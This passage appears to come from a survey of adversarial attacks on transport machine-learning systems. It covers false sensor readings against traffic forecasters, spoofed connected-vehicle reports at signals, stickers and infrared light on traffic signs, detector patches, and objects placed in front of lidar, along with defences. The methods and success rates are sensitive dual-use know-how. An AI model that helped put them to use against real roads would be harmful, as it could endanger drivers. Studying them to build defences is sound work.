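An attacker who wants to fake traffic may also be able to falsify road sensor readings. The most common type of sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of wire in the pavement that responds to the metal of a passing vehicle. Forecasting models combine readings from hundreds of sensors to predict traffic over the next hour, and navigation services and traffic signals can use these forecasts.

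Most of these models are graph neural networks, with a node for each sensor and links between sensors that are close together by road. Zhang attacks five such models using recorded data from California. One dataset, PEMS-BAY, contains speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, and another, METR-LA, from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County. The models read the last twelve five-minute values from every sensor and forecast the next twelve, so an input from PEMS-BAY contains 3,900 speeds.

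Suppose sensors A, B and C stand in a row, and a simple model forecasts the speed at each sensor as 60% of its own reading plus 40% of its neighbours' average. If all three read 65 mph, every forecast is 65. If an attacker makes B report 35, the forecast for B falls to $0.6\times35+0.4\times65=47$ mph. The forecasts for A and C fall to 53, although nobody touched those sensors. Adding layers to the model would spread the error farther along the road.

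### Network averages and local harm

Earlier researchers exploited this spread in their attacks and measured it across the whole network. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models*, Liu, Liu and Jiang (2022) let their attacker alter a tenth of the sensors. They scaled speeds to lie between 0 and 1 and set $\varepsilon=0.5$, so an altered reading could be off by up to half the full range. They nevertheless describe this limit as imperceptible to people. On PEMS-BAY, the attack roughly tripled the average error of Graph WaveNet, one of the models that Zhang later attacked, from 1.98 to 6.13. They report this as a 68% degradation because they divide the increase by the error after the attack, rather than by the original error as is usual.

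An average increase in error of 4.2 mph could mean that all 325 forecasts are about 4 mph worse, or that 33 are about 41 mph worse and the rest are unchanged. The difference matters to someone who wants to empty one road. The paper also gives a "local" error, which compares forecasts with and without the attack, but this too is an average over every sensor.

The attacker uses gradients to choose sensors and may change the choice as traffic changes. An intruder in the data centre could do this, but a person with equipment beside the road could not. Choosing sensors this way added little on Graph WaveNet, since attacking random sensors still raised the error to 5.90.

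*Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun, 2021) had already reduced the number of altered sensors to one. The attack changed the speed reading at one of 200 sensors by up to 15 km/h, after a search for the sensor whose corruption would disturb the most forecasts. The percentage error across the network rose by about 15% to 17% of its normal value, depending on the model, and for roughly a tenth of the sensors it rose by more than 30%. An attacker with one device can therefore affect distant forecasts, but the average effect is modest.

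Both studies also had to attack forecasts without knowing the right answer, because the traffic being forecast had not happened yet. Attacks on images do not have this problem. Liu, Liu and Jiang used the model's own forecast as a stand-in for the truth and pushed the attacked forecast away from it. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun aimed for the opposite of current traffic, so that a fast road would appear slow and vice versa.

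### Five limits on the attacker

Zhang argues that an attacker in practice would have less access than these studies assume and a narrower goal. The threat model has five parts:

- The attacker does not know the deployed model and has to train a substitute on public data.
- The attacker can alter only a small set of sensors, $S_a$.
- The attacker can read only some of the sensors, $S_o$, and has to estimate the rest.
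- The goal is to change the forecast for a chosen set of sensors, $S_t$, such as those along one route.
- False readings must be physically plausible, in the sense described earlier, instead of staying within the bound $\varepsilon$.

Zhang also assumes that the attacker can read every sensor they can alter. That is reasonable if the attacker has broken into the sensor's electronics. An attacker who interferes with a loop sensor from outside may not see its readings, although they can watch the traffic.

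The experiments relax some of these limits. Most results, including all the comparisons of defences, assume a white-box attacker, because Zhang wants an upper bound on the damage. The attacker also alters the whole hour of readings from each chosen sensor. A roadside attacker would have to start an hour before the forecast and could not revise a reading once the sensor had sent it. Zhang's formula optimises each hour separately, and if the results disagreed where the hours overlap, Ali and colleagues' consistency check would reject them. A slowdown planned in advance would avoid the problem.

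This attacker can write almost any plausible value, as a direct-input attacker can, but only at a few locations, like an attacker who places devices.

### Five sensors on one road

Zhang first ran an ordinary bounded attack as a baseline, using 30 steps of PGD with $\varepsilon=0.5$ on five connected sensors, and measured the forecast error at those same five. On PEMS-BAY, the error of DCRNN, a model that processes the hour step by step, rose from 2.0 to 29.0 mph. The error of STTN, the most resistant model on that dataset, rose from 2.1 to 5.5 mph. On the third dataset, PeMS-D4, which records vehicle counts instead of speeds, DCRNN's error rose from 6.2 to 152.7 vehicles per five minutes.

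The network average conceals most of this. If forecasts elsewhere do not change, then

$$\Delta\text{MAE}_{\text{network}}=\frac{|S_t|}{N}\,\Delta\text{MAE}_{S_t},$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error and $N$ is the number of sensors. For DCRNN on PEMS-BAY, an increase of 27 mph at five sensors adds only $27\times5/325\approx0.4$ mph to the average. For STTN the addition is about 0.05 mph, which an operator who monitors average accuracy would probably never notice.

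Zhang then compared ways of choosing the five sensors. There are 29 billion possible sets, too many to test. The table gives the error after the attack, in mph.

| Sensors chosen | Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, METR-LA | STGCN, PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most links in the road graph | 9.7 | 5.2 | 40.2 | 13.4 |
| Highest gradients | 8.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 11.0 |
| Connected route | 8.0 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 12.0 |
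| Random | 8.4 | 7.0 | 29.7 | 12.0 |

Choosing the sensors with the most links, which requires only a public road map, worked best in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it worked worst and random selection worked best. Zhang concludes that knowing the model does little to help an attacker choose locations.

The comparison has a weakness, though, because it scores each method only on the five sensors that method selects for attack. The table therefore suggests which forecasts are easiest to spoil. It doesn't show which sensors most affect a particular road, and an attacker would need to know that to misdirect drivers there. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun scored the whole network instead, and the best-connected sensor was a poor target. Attacking it raised one model's error by 4.5%, compared with 15.2% for the sensor their search found. They suggest that a well-connected sensor's many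 neighbours dilute its false readings.

When the attacker could not read every sensor, Zhang estimated the missing readings by interpolation, using the smoothest values that agreed with the known ones. If two unread sensors lie between one that reads 60 mph and one that reads 30, this method gives them 50 and 40. The attack grew stronger as the attacker observed more of the network, and interpolation worked better than replacing the missing readings with zeros. With interpolated readings, attacks built on a substitute model did about as well as those built with full observation.

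For the transfer test, Zhang used each of the five models as a substitute for each of the others on all three datasets. All 60 combinations increased the error on the target road, though by less than a white-box attack did. Liu, Liu and Jiang had found something similar with many more sensors. An attack using a substitute raised the network error from 1.98 to 4.56, while an attacker with full access to the model and data raised it from 2.03 to 6.47. Keeping a model secret therefore weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. However, a real service may train on private data, and a substitute trained on public data could then resemble its model less closely.

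### False readings that look like a traffic jam

Zhang's main attack has no bound on the size of a change. It tries to make the altered readings resemble the start of a real jam by minimising

$$\sum_{i\in S_t}\ell\big(f(X+\delta)_i,\,y^{\text{jam}}\big)+0.02\,\lVert\delta\rVert_1+1.0\,R_{\text{space}}(X+\delta)+0.3\,R_{\text{time}}(X+\delta).$$

Here $X$ is the hour of true readings. The first term measures how far the forecasts for the target road are from $y^{\text{jam}}$, a low speed the attacker chooses. Computing it requires no knowledge of future traffic. The second term adds up the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker alters readings only where it helps.

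The third term, $R_{\text{space}}$, adds up the gaps between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours. The fourth penalises sudden changes in how fast a reading rises or falls:

$$R_{\text{time}}(Z)=\sum_{i,t}\lvert Z_{i,t}-2Z_{i,t-1}+Z_{i,t-2}\rvert .$$

A sensor that reports 60, 50 and then 40 mph incurs no penalty, because the speed falls steadily. One that reports 60, 60 and then 40 mph incurs a penalty of 20.

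The spatial term gives the attacker a reason to alter sensors beyond the target road. Suppose five sensors in the middle of a long straight road report 35 mph while all the others report 65. At each end of the false jam, the last slow sensor and the first fast one each differ from their neighbours' average by 15 mph, which adds up to a penalty of 30. If the attacker also lowers the first sensor outside the jam to 50 mph, the penalty at that end falls to 15.

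Zhang's default attack alters every immediate neighbour of the five target sensors. On a straight road that means altering at least seven sensors, and junctions would add more, so an attacker with five devices could not carry it out.

The next table gives the error, in mph, on the target road in PEMS-BAY under this attack. The second column is for models given the reinforced adversarial training described earlier, which uses bounded attacks. Zhang trained the models in the third column on the jam-like attack itself and added a detector to those in the fourth.

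| Model | No defence | Trained on bounded attacks | Trained on jam-like attacks | With detector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |

Training on bounded attacks often failed as a defence. Across all three datasets, it made the error worse than no defence in 5 of 15 settings and reduced it by 3% to 27% in another 8. In the other two, both with STTN, it cut the error by about half and by nearly two-thirds. On PeMS-D4, STTN did better with this training than with either defence designed for the jam-like attack.

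Liu, Liu and Jiang had reported much better results for adversarial training, which reduced the error under attack from about 6.1 to 2.5 on PEMS-BAY. However, they tested it against bounded attacks similar to those used in training. Zhang attributes the later failures to the shape of the new attack, arguing that a model that learns to ignore a plausible slowdown will also ignore real jams. But the jam-like attack also makes larger changes and alters more sensors, and either difference could defeat a model trained on small changes. Running both attacks on the same sensors with the same maximum change would show how much the shape matters.

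Some of the largest errors also make the danger look greater than it is. On METR-LA, the undefended STAGGCN was off by an average of 105 mph, which is possible only if some of its forecasts were negative or above 100 mph. An operator could discard those forecasts with a simple range check.

### A detector that tells the model what to distrust

Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, gives each sensor a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The detector compares the sensor's readings with those upstream and downstream and checks for unnatural changes over time. Comparing neighbouring sensors can expose false readings even when they agree with one another, because the false jam must border real traffic somewhere.

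VetTraffic keeps a suspicious reading rather than replacing it with its neighbours' average, which would fail if the attacker had altered the neighbours too. It passes the reading, the suspicion score and the neighbours' values to a small network called an adapter, which adds a correction to the forecasting model's input. The correction starts at zero, so at first the system behaves exactly like the adversarially trained model inside it. Zhang then trains only the detector and the adapter, using attacks that take both into account.

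Compared with adversarial training on the jam-like attack, VetTraffic reduced the error by between 1% and 25% in 13 of 15 settings, made no difference in one, and was slightly worse in one. It did not reduce accuracy on normal data. But the error on the target road usually remained several times the error without an attack, and neither defence helped Graph WaveNet much on METR-LA. Its error there was 30.5 mph with no defence and 26.6 mph with the detector.

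When the attacker also altered the neighbours' neighbours, VetTraffic again did better in 13 of 15 settings. Both defences weakened as the false jam spread. For STGCN on PEMS-BAY, widening the attack from one ring of neighbours to three raised the error from 13.7 to 34.8 mph with adversarial training and from 12.6 to 32.8 mph with the detector. The wider attack requires altering many more sensors, which is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to reach each one.

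An attacker who also tried to keep the suspicion scores low raised the error for Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY only from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. Increasing the number of optimisation steps from 10 to 80 had a larger effect, raising the error from 5.1 to 23.8 mph. Zhang takes this as evidence that the defence does not merely hide useful gradients from the attacker. It also means that the main results, which use 40 steps, understate what a white-box attacker could achieve, because such an attacker can run more steps on a private copy of the model with very little effort.

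The detector flagged between 62% and 100% of attacks and raised no false alarms on the slowest quarter of the normal data. Most slow traffic is routine rush-hour congestion, though, so this is weaker evidence that the detector would avoid false alarms during crashes and sudden closures. Zhang acknowledges that an unusual real event could look like an attack.

In *Logic-Diff*, An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) instead have engineers write explicit rules for sensor data, for example that readings must change smoothly or that congestion at one sensor must soon reach the next. Their system repairs readings that break the rules and then corrects the forecast. They include frozen, replayed and invented sensor readings in their tests, but treat these "physical" attacks as black-box and gradient attacks as white-box. The attacker's knowledge and access therefore vary together, so the comparison cannot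 separate their effects.

### A false slowdown of ten miles per hour

In one example from PEMS-BAY, Zhang's attacker makes five freeway sensors and their immediate neighbours report a mild slowdown. The readings fall from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, while the true speed is 68.1 mph. The travel times below are for five miles of road.

| | Speed | Travel time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True traffic | 68.1 mph | 4 min 24 s | – |
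| Forecast with no defence | 31 mph | 9 min 41 s | 120% |
| Forecast after training on jam-like attacks | 53.9 mph | 5 min 34 s | 26% |
| Forecast with the detector | 60.3 mph | 4 min 59 s | 13% |

Zhang writes that the attack lengthens the estimated trip by 26%, enough to make a service reroute drivers. That figure matches the result for the adversarially trained model. However, the extra 70 seconds diverts drivers only if another route is less than 70 seconds slower. With the detector, the other route must be less than 34 seconds slower.

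A forecast that repeated the latest reading would have been 58.6 mph, which is more accurate than the forecasts from both the undefended model and the adversarially trained one. Only about 10 mph of the undefended model's 37 mph error comes from the sensor readings. The rest arises because the model predicts a jam from a small slowdown. This is useful on ordinary days, when a small slowdown is often the start of a jam.

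### From recorded data to the roadside

Zhang altered numbers in public datasets and did not attack any physical sensor. The preprint argues that electromagnetic interference can make a loop detect a vehicle that isn't there or miss one that is, but the three studies it cites for this seem, judging by their titles, to be about analogue sensors in general and temperature control.

More direct evidence comes from the University of California. *Exploring Sensor Threats and Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Traffic Controllers* (Al Faruque, Moghaddas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that inductive loops are vulnerable to new kinds of cyber and physical attack. UC ITS, the university's transportation institute, lists congestion and dangerous traffic signals among the possible consequences. *Securing Intelligent Intersections*, a thesis from the Irvine campus, examines how false loop signals affect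 traffic flow and vehicle tracking.

An attacker may not need to touch the loop. At the 2014 DEF CON hacker conference, Cesar Cerrudo of the security firm IOActive presented weaknesses in wireless road sensors and the equipment that relays their data. Dark Reading's *Researcher Finds Potholes In Vehicle Traffic Control Systems* reported that hundreds of thousands of devices were at risk.

None of this shows that someone could produce Zhang's false slowdown on a freeway. A device beside a loop affects individual vehicle detections, while the forecasting model uses speeds averaged over five minutes. The attacker would have to create false detections that make the average fall smoothly at seven or more sensors at once. Breaking into the sensors' electronics or communications would make that much easier, but it would also be much closer to a direct-input attack.

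### One car at a traffic signal

A single device can have more effect when the system gives its reports special weight. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied I-SIG, a signal controller sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, and the controller sets green times to minimise total delay. In trials at real intersections, it had reduced delay by 26.6%.

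The attacker has one car with valid credentials, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station. The attacker cannot pose as several cars but can report a false speed and position for this one. Because the attacker knows the control algorithm and receives the same broadcasts as the controller, they can test several false reports on a laptop and send the most damaging one.

One false report could have a large effect, even at an intersection handling over 100 vehicles at a time, because of how the software planned. The controller's computer was slow, so by default the software planned only two stages ahead and gave each direction one green period in the plan. If a car reported that it would arrive very late, the controller held the light green for it while everyone else waited. In simulated traffic, this increased total delay by 68.1% on average. I-SIG had reduced delay to 0.734 of its former level,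 so delay under attack was $0.734\times1.681\approx1.23$ times that former level, or 23% worse than with no such system.

The second weakness appears while many cars still lack the radio. I-SIG estimates how many of these cars are waiting by finding the farthest stopped car that broadcasts and assuming a full queue in front of it, with one car every 6.56 metres. If the attacker's car falsely reports that it has stopped 300 metres back in an empty lane, the controller adds about 45 nonexistent cars to its estimate.

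Chen and colleagues simulated an hour of this attack at a real intersection, using traffic they had filmed and counted there. When half the cars had radios, the attack increased total delay by 193%. In one run with radios in three-quarters of the cars, queues for the left turn spilled into the other lanes, and 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. When every car had a radio and the controller planned five stages ahead, the same attacker could increase delay by only 4.8%.

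*Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020) calls attacks of this kind indirect, because the attacker influences the controller's decisions with false data. In a direct attack, someone opens the roadside cabinet or breaks into the traffic management centre and changes the signals. Chen and colleagues recommend checking the cars' messages against sensors the city controls, such as the loops already buried at the stop line. These loops detect the metal of a car above them, so an attacker sending false radio messages would have to falsify the loop's signal as well.

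## Lamps, stickers and placed objects against cameras and laser scanners

One object in front of a camera can change thousands of inputs. A phone adds to a few counts, but a sticker that fills 100 by 100 pixels of a colour photograph changes 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The new pixel values depend on how the camera records the sticker.

### From the object to the pixel

Several things alter a pattern on its way from the attacker's design to the classifier:

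- **Printing:** a printer can't reproduce every colour, and makes small errors in those it can.
- **Light:** sun, shade and weather change how bright the object looks.
- **Distance and angle:** a sign grows in the picture as a car approaches, and looks narrower from the side.
- **The camera:** it adjusts exposure and colour balance, blurs the picture when it moves, and may record infrared light that people can't see.
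- **Software:** it usually cuts the sign out of the picture and resizes it for the classifier.

Resizing alone removes fine detail. If the software shrinks a 76-centimetre stop sign to 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers about 2.4 centimetres of the sign, and any finer pattern blurs into an average. The attacker also can't alter the background, which changes as the car moves.

Attackers usually handle these uncertainties with Expectation over Transformation, the averaging described earlier, but a pattern can have a good average and still fail under some conditions. Suppose an attacker measures the loss of three sticker patterns at three distances, and a pattern fools the classifier when its loss is below 1.

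| Pattern | 20 metres | 10 metres | 5 metres | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.50 |

An attacker who optimised for a single photograph taken at 10 metres might choose A, which fails at the other distances. Averaging over the distances rules out A but ranks C above B, even though C fails at 5 metres and B never fails. Whether C's failure matters depends on how the car responds to a single correct reading.

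### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack of this kind dates from 2017. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit. Their attacker is white-box and minimises

$$\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert+\text{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{i}\,J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big).$$

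Here $M$ is a mask that keeps the perturbation on chosen parts of the sign, and the first term limits the perturbation's size. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. The last term averages the classifier's error over many pictures $x_i$ of the sign, and $T_i$ turns and scales the sticker to match each one. Some are real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulated changes can miss physical effects. Others are artificially cropped, brightened or distorted.

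Eykholt and colleagues chose where to put the stickers by first optimising a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few areas. They then used the mask to confine the perturbation to those areas and optimised again.

They tested the results on two small classifiers they trained themselves, LISA-CNN on American signs and GTSRB-CNN mostly on German ones. Each stationary test used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. For the moving tests, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car and classified every tenth frame.

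| Attack | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Stickers like abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The figures count only images that the classifier read as the chosen speed limit. They show that a fixed pattern can fool a classifier despite large changes in viewpoint. But the classifier had an easier task than a car would, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture by hand so that the attacked signs lined up with those used in the optimisation. When they cropped less carefully, the average success of the abstract-art stickers fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though the two classifiers still gave some wrong answer in 90% and 100% of cases respectively.

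The graffiti stickers failed five times, all within 10 feet of the sign, and in four of those cases the classifier correctly read "stop". A correct reading that late might be of little use to a driver, but it could still trigger the brakes.

### Infrared light on traffic signs

Stickers are visible and stay in place after the attack. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025; presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) instead uses a pattern of infrared light that a camera can record but a driver can't see. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes less than a minute to set up. The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter, which many carmakers leave out because the filter makes cameras perform worse in the dark.

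The lamp stood 2 metres from the sign. In the stationary tests, the camera was 4 metres from the sign by default, or 7 metres for attacks meant to hide the sign. Each percentage in these tests is the share of ten light patterns that worked. In the driving tests, the car approached from 30 metres away, and each percentage is the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

| Intended effect | Indoors | Outdoors | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
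|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong reading | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The success rate stayed high at most camera positions between 4 and 9 metres, though it fell to 50% at one of the steeper angles. Zimmer and colleagues drove no faster than 30 km/h for safety reasons.

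Daylight is a more serious limit. The physical tests were run at about 1,000 lux, which is typical of an overcast day, whereas full daylight is usually above 10,000. In digital simulations, the attack made a classifier of German signs label a stop sign as a speed limit in 69% of cases at 2,000 lux, 15% at 4,000 and 1% at 5,000. A lamp of fixed strength adds relatively less light as the surroundings get brighter, so the attack is most plausible at dusk, at night or in heavy shade.

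This attacker does not have the model's weights and sees only the scores that the classifier gives to each possible sign. They search by changing parts of the pattern at random and keeping any change that helps. In a digital comparison, this search succeeded 95.1% of the time, against 74.6% for an older white-box method that optimises the shape and position of infrared patches. The new attacker did better despite knowing less about the model because they could light almost any part of the sign, while the older method had tighter limits on shape.

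Patterns designed for one classifier also worked on others in 56% to 77% of cases. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to interact with the classifier in the target car. That is plausible, but an attacker who never did so would often fail.

The proposed defence uses a general image-segmentation model to count the separate shapes on a sign. The light pattern adds edges, so a sign with too many shapes is suspect. With this check, attacks succeeded on 2% of stationary images and 25% of images from the moving car, and 100% and 97% of normal images were accepted, respectively. Distant signs are small and harder to segment, which probably explains the difference.

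Zimmer and colleagues chose the threshold using the same image collection on which they report these results, so results on new images might be worse. They also tested patterns that were not designed to evade the check, whereas an adaptive attacker could try simpler ones. In simulation, cutting the pattern from 192 squares to 16 lowered the rate of wrong readings only from 94% to 87%.

### Tests on commercial cars

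None of these classifiers came from a car on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an attack that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, without access to its model. Such success was rare in a broader test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), in which Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four car models sold in the United States. They used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the patterns on public sign-recognition models because carmakers keep theirs secret.

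Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The reproduced attacks worked about as well as reported, or better, on the original researchers' own models, so poor reproduction doesn't explain the gap. Still, some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one attack whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%.

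Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a feature they call spatial memorisation. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it stores the sign and its location until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once.

Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

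$$P(\text{hide a sign})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{create a sign})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

Over 20 independent moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout, while an attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of getting it into memory. But neighbouring video frames look alike, so failures would tend to cluster and the real gap would be smaller. Hiding would still be harder, and Wang and colleagues prove that it is never easier than creating under their model.

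Averaging over viewing conditions therefore suits some attacks better than others. Pattern C in the earlier table has the best average but fails to hide the sign at 5 metres. An attacker who wants to hide the sign should prefer B and minimise the worst loss, not the average loss.

Memory also changes what the infrared results mean. Hiding a sign in 80% of frames would probably fail against a car that remembers it from the other 20%. Even the most reliable attack, which failed in one frame out of 163, could fail overall if the car read the sign correctly in that frame and needed only one frame to remember it. If an attack made a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, the car might remember both, and the result would depend on which one it obeyed.

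In the tests on commercial cars, the attackers didn't know the target model, so these tests can't separate the effect of missing knowledge from the effect of limited access. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with memory included, the apparent success rates of some attacks fell from 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even in white-box settings. Knowing the model's weights doesn't help much if the sticker has to work in every frame as the car approaches and the attacker can't control the approach.

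### Budgets measured in area

The number of devices is a poor measure of the strength of an attack on a camera, because a postage stamp and a billboard are each one object but change very different numbers of pixels. Researchers therefore usually measure the budget as the share of the image that a patch covers.

An area budget limits how many pixels change but allows each to change by any amount the printer can produce. In a linear model with pixel values between 0 and 1, the best gain from a patch is

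$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{i\in R}|w_i|\,r_i\quad\text{with}\quad R\text{ covering at most a share } a \text{ of the image}.$$

$R$ is the region under the patch, and $r_i$ is how far value $i$ can move in the direction that helps the attacker. If every value starts at 0.5 and all weights have the same size, the gain is $0.5a\sum_i|w_i|$. A direct-input attacker gains $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so the two are equal when $\varepsilon=0.5a$. A patch over 3.7% of the image then matches a bound of about 5/255 on every pixel. If some parts of the image matter more than others, the patch gains more, because the attacker can place it over those parts.

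*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) measures how an attack's success depends on the patch's area. The attacker sees a detector's scores but not its weights, and searches for both the patch's pattern and its position. The patch starts small and grows only when the search stops making progress. The table compares this method with patches of two fixed sizes on three object detectors.

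| Detector | Patch over 3.7% of image | Patch over 14.8% of image | Growing patch | Median area of growing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 48.2% | 71.1% | 77.5% | 8.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 66.2% | 79.6% | 89.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOS | 36.0% | 55.4% | 59.1% | 8.3% |

Quadrupling the area of a fixed patch raised success by only 13 to 23 percentage points. The growing patch did better with less area, which suggests that a good search can help more than a bigger patch. On Faster R-CNN, half the patches needed less than 1% of the image.

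But one of those figures is doubtful. MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector's score for the object falls by at least 0.25 and ends below 0.10. Their table gives a drop of 0.075 for the growing patch on Faster R-CNN. If 89.7% of attacks met that rule, 0.075 can't be the average or median drop, so either the column measures something else or the success rate is wrong.

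A large patch can also hide an object by covering it. The published comparisons do not include a blank patch of the same size, which would show how much of the effect comes from the pattern.

The results also overstate what a placed-device attacker can do, because the search makes a new patch for each image. A real patch has to work in every frame, and its area in the image shrinks with the square of the distance. If a patch covers 8% of the image at 5 metres, it covers about 2% at 10 metres and 0.5% at 20. A physical attacker chooses the patch's size in centimetres, and the camera's position then determines how many pixels it covers.

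MohajerAnsari and colleagues printed one patch, attached it to bottles and photographed them under four conditions from 40 to 54 centimetres away. In two, YOLOv5 detected a chair and a television monitor. In the other two it still detected a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but drew the box in the wrong place. Those two cases would have counted as failures under the rule for the digital tests.

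### Objects in front of a laser scanner

Many self-driving cars also use lidar, a laser scanner that measures how long each pulse of light takes to return. It records where the pulses hit something as a list of points, called a point cloud. If a pulse travels in direction $u$ and first meets a surface at distance $r$, the scanner adds the point $r\,u$ to the cloud.

An ordinary solid object placed in the beam can only make $r$ smaller. It adds points on its own surface and removes those that the beam would have produced further away. An attacker who wants extra points in one place therefore also creates a shadow behind them, a side effect like those in the malware research.

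Distance limits this attack much as it limits a patch. If neighbouring beams are $\alpha$ apart horizontally and $\beta$ apart vertically, in radians, a flat object of width $w$ and height $h$ facing the scanner receives about

$$\frac{w\,h}{\alpha\,\beta\,r^2}$$

points. With beams 0.2° and 0.4° apart, a board one metre wide and half a metre high gets about 200 points at 10 metres, but only about 13 at 40 metres.

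An attacker can optimise either the object's shape or its position. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) optimises the shape so that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, fails to detect the object. In simulation, one shape evaded detection at all nine positions it was optimised for. The researchers then 3D-printed a full-size object and tested it by driving a car fitted with a real scanner.

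In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) optimised the positions of ordinary objects instead, so the attacker doesn't need to manufacture a precise shape. This also greatly reduces the number of unknowns, because the attacker chooses only $2k$ coordinates for $k$ objects on the ground, however many points the scanner records. Zhu and colleagues also attacked models that label each part of a scene, and showed that simple objects on the road, such as cardboard and traffic signs, could hide a vehicle or make the road surface look like roadside vegetation.

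Later work extended the attack from a car's detection of objects to its prediction of where other vehicles will go. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker places pieces of cardboard that resemble signs and billboards near another vehicle. The cardboard adds points to the laser scan, which distort how the victim's car perceives that vehicle and therefore the predicted path. The experiments include cardboard at random positions as a comparison, which is important because any clutter might cause errors. They also test boards moved 0.3 metres from their planned positions, to allow for careless placement.

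Some attackers use no object. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes signal-injection attacks, in which a laser aimed at the scanner creates points for an object that doesn't exist. These points don't have to follow the rule that an object blocks the beams behind it, but the attacker has to hit the sensor with the laser, whereas a piece of cardboard only has to be in the right place when the car arrives.

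### Training on pixel changes and on patches

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, tested whether adversarial training with small changes to every pixel also protects person detectors against placed objects. They used a printed patch and two kinds of patterned clothing, one with a repeating texture and one that looks like camouflage. The attacker always knew the defended model's weights.

The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the detector finds more people and makes fewer false detections. "Pixel changes" means changes of at most 4/255 to each value, and that row shows the better result of two methods against each attack.

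| Training | Printed patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pixel changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and pixel changes | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on pixel changes helped against all three attacks. Against both kinds of clothing, it did better than every defence in the comparison that used no adversarial training. Training only on patches did not help, even against a patch. It probably failed against clothing because clothes cover much more of a person than the training patches did. Larger training patches didn't solve this, because they destroyed too much of the picture for the detector to learn from.

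PBCAT combines the two kinds of change. During training, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random square within the box around an object.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and compute the gradient in each.
3. Keep the half with the largest gradients and make strong changes there.
4. Add weak changes to every pixel in the image.
5. Train the detector on the result.

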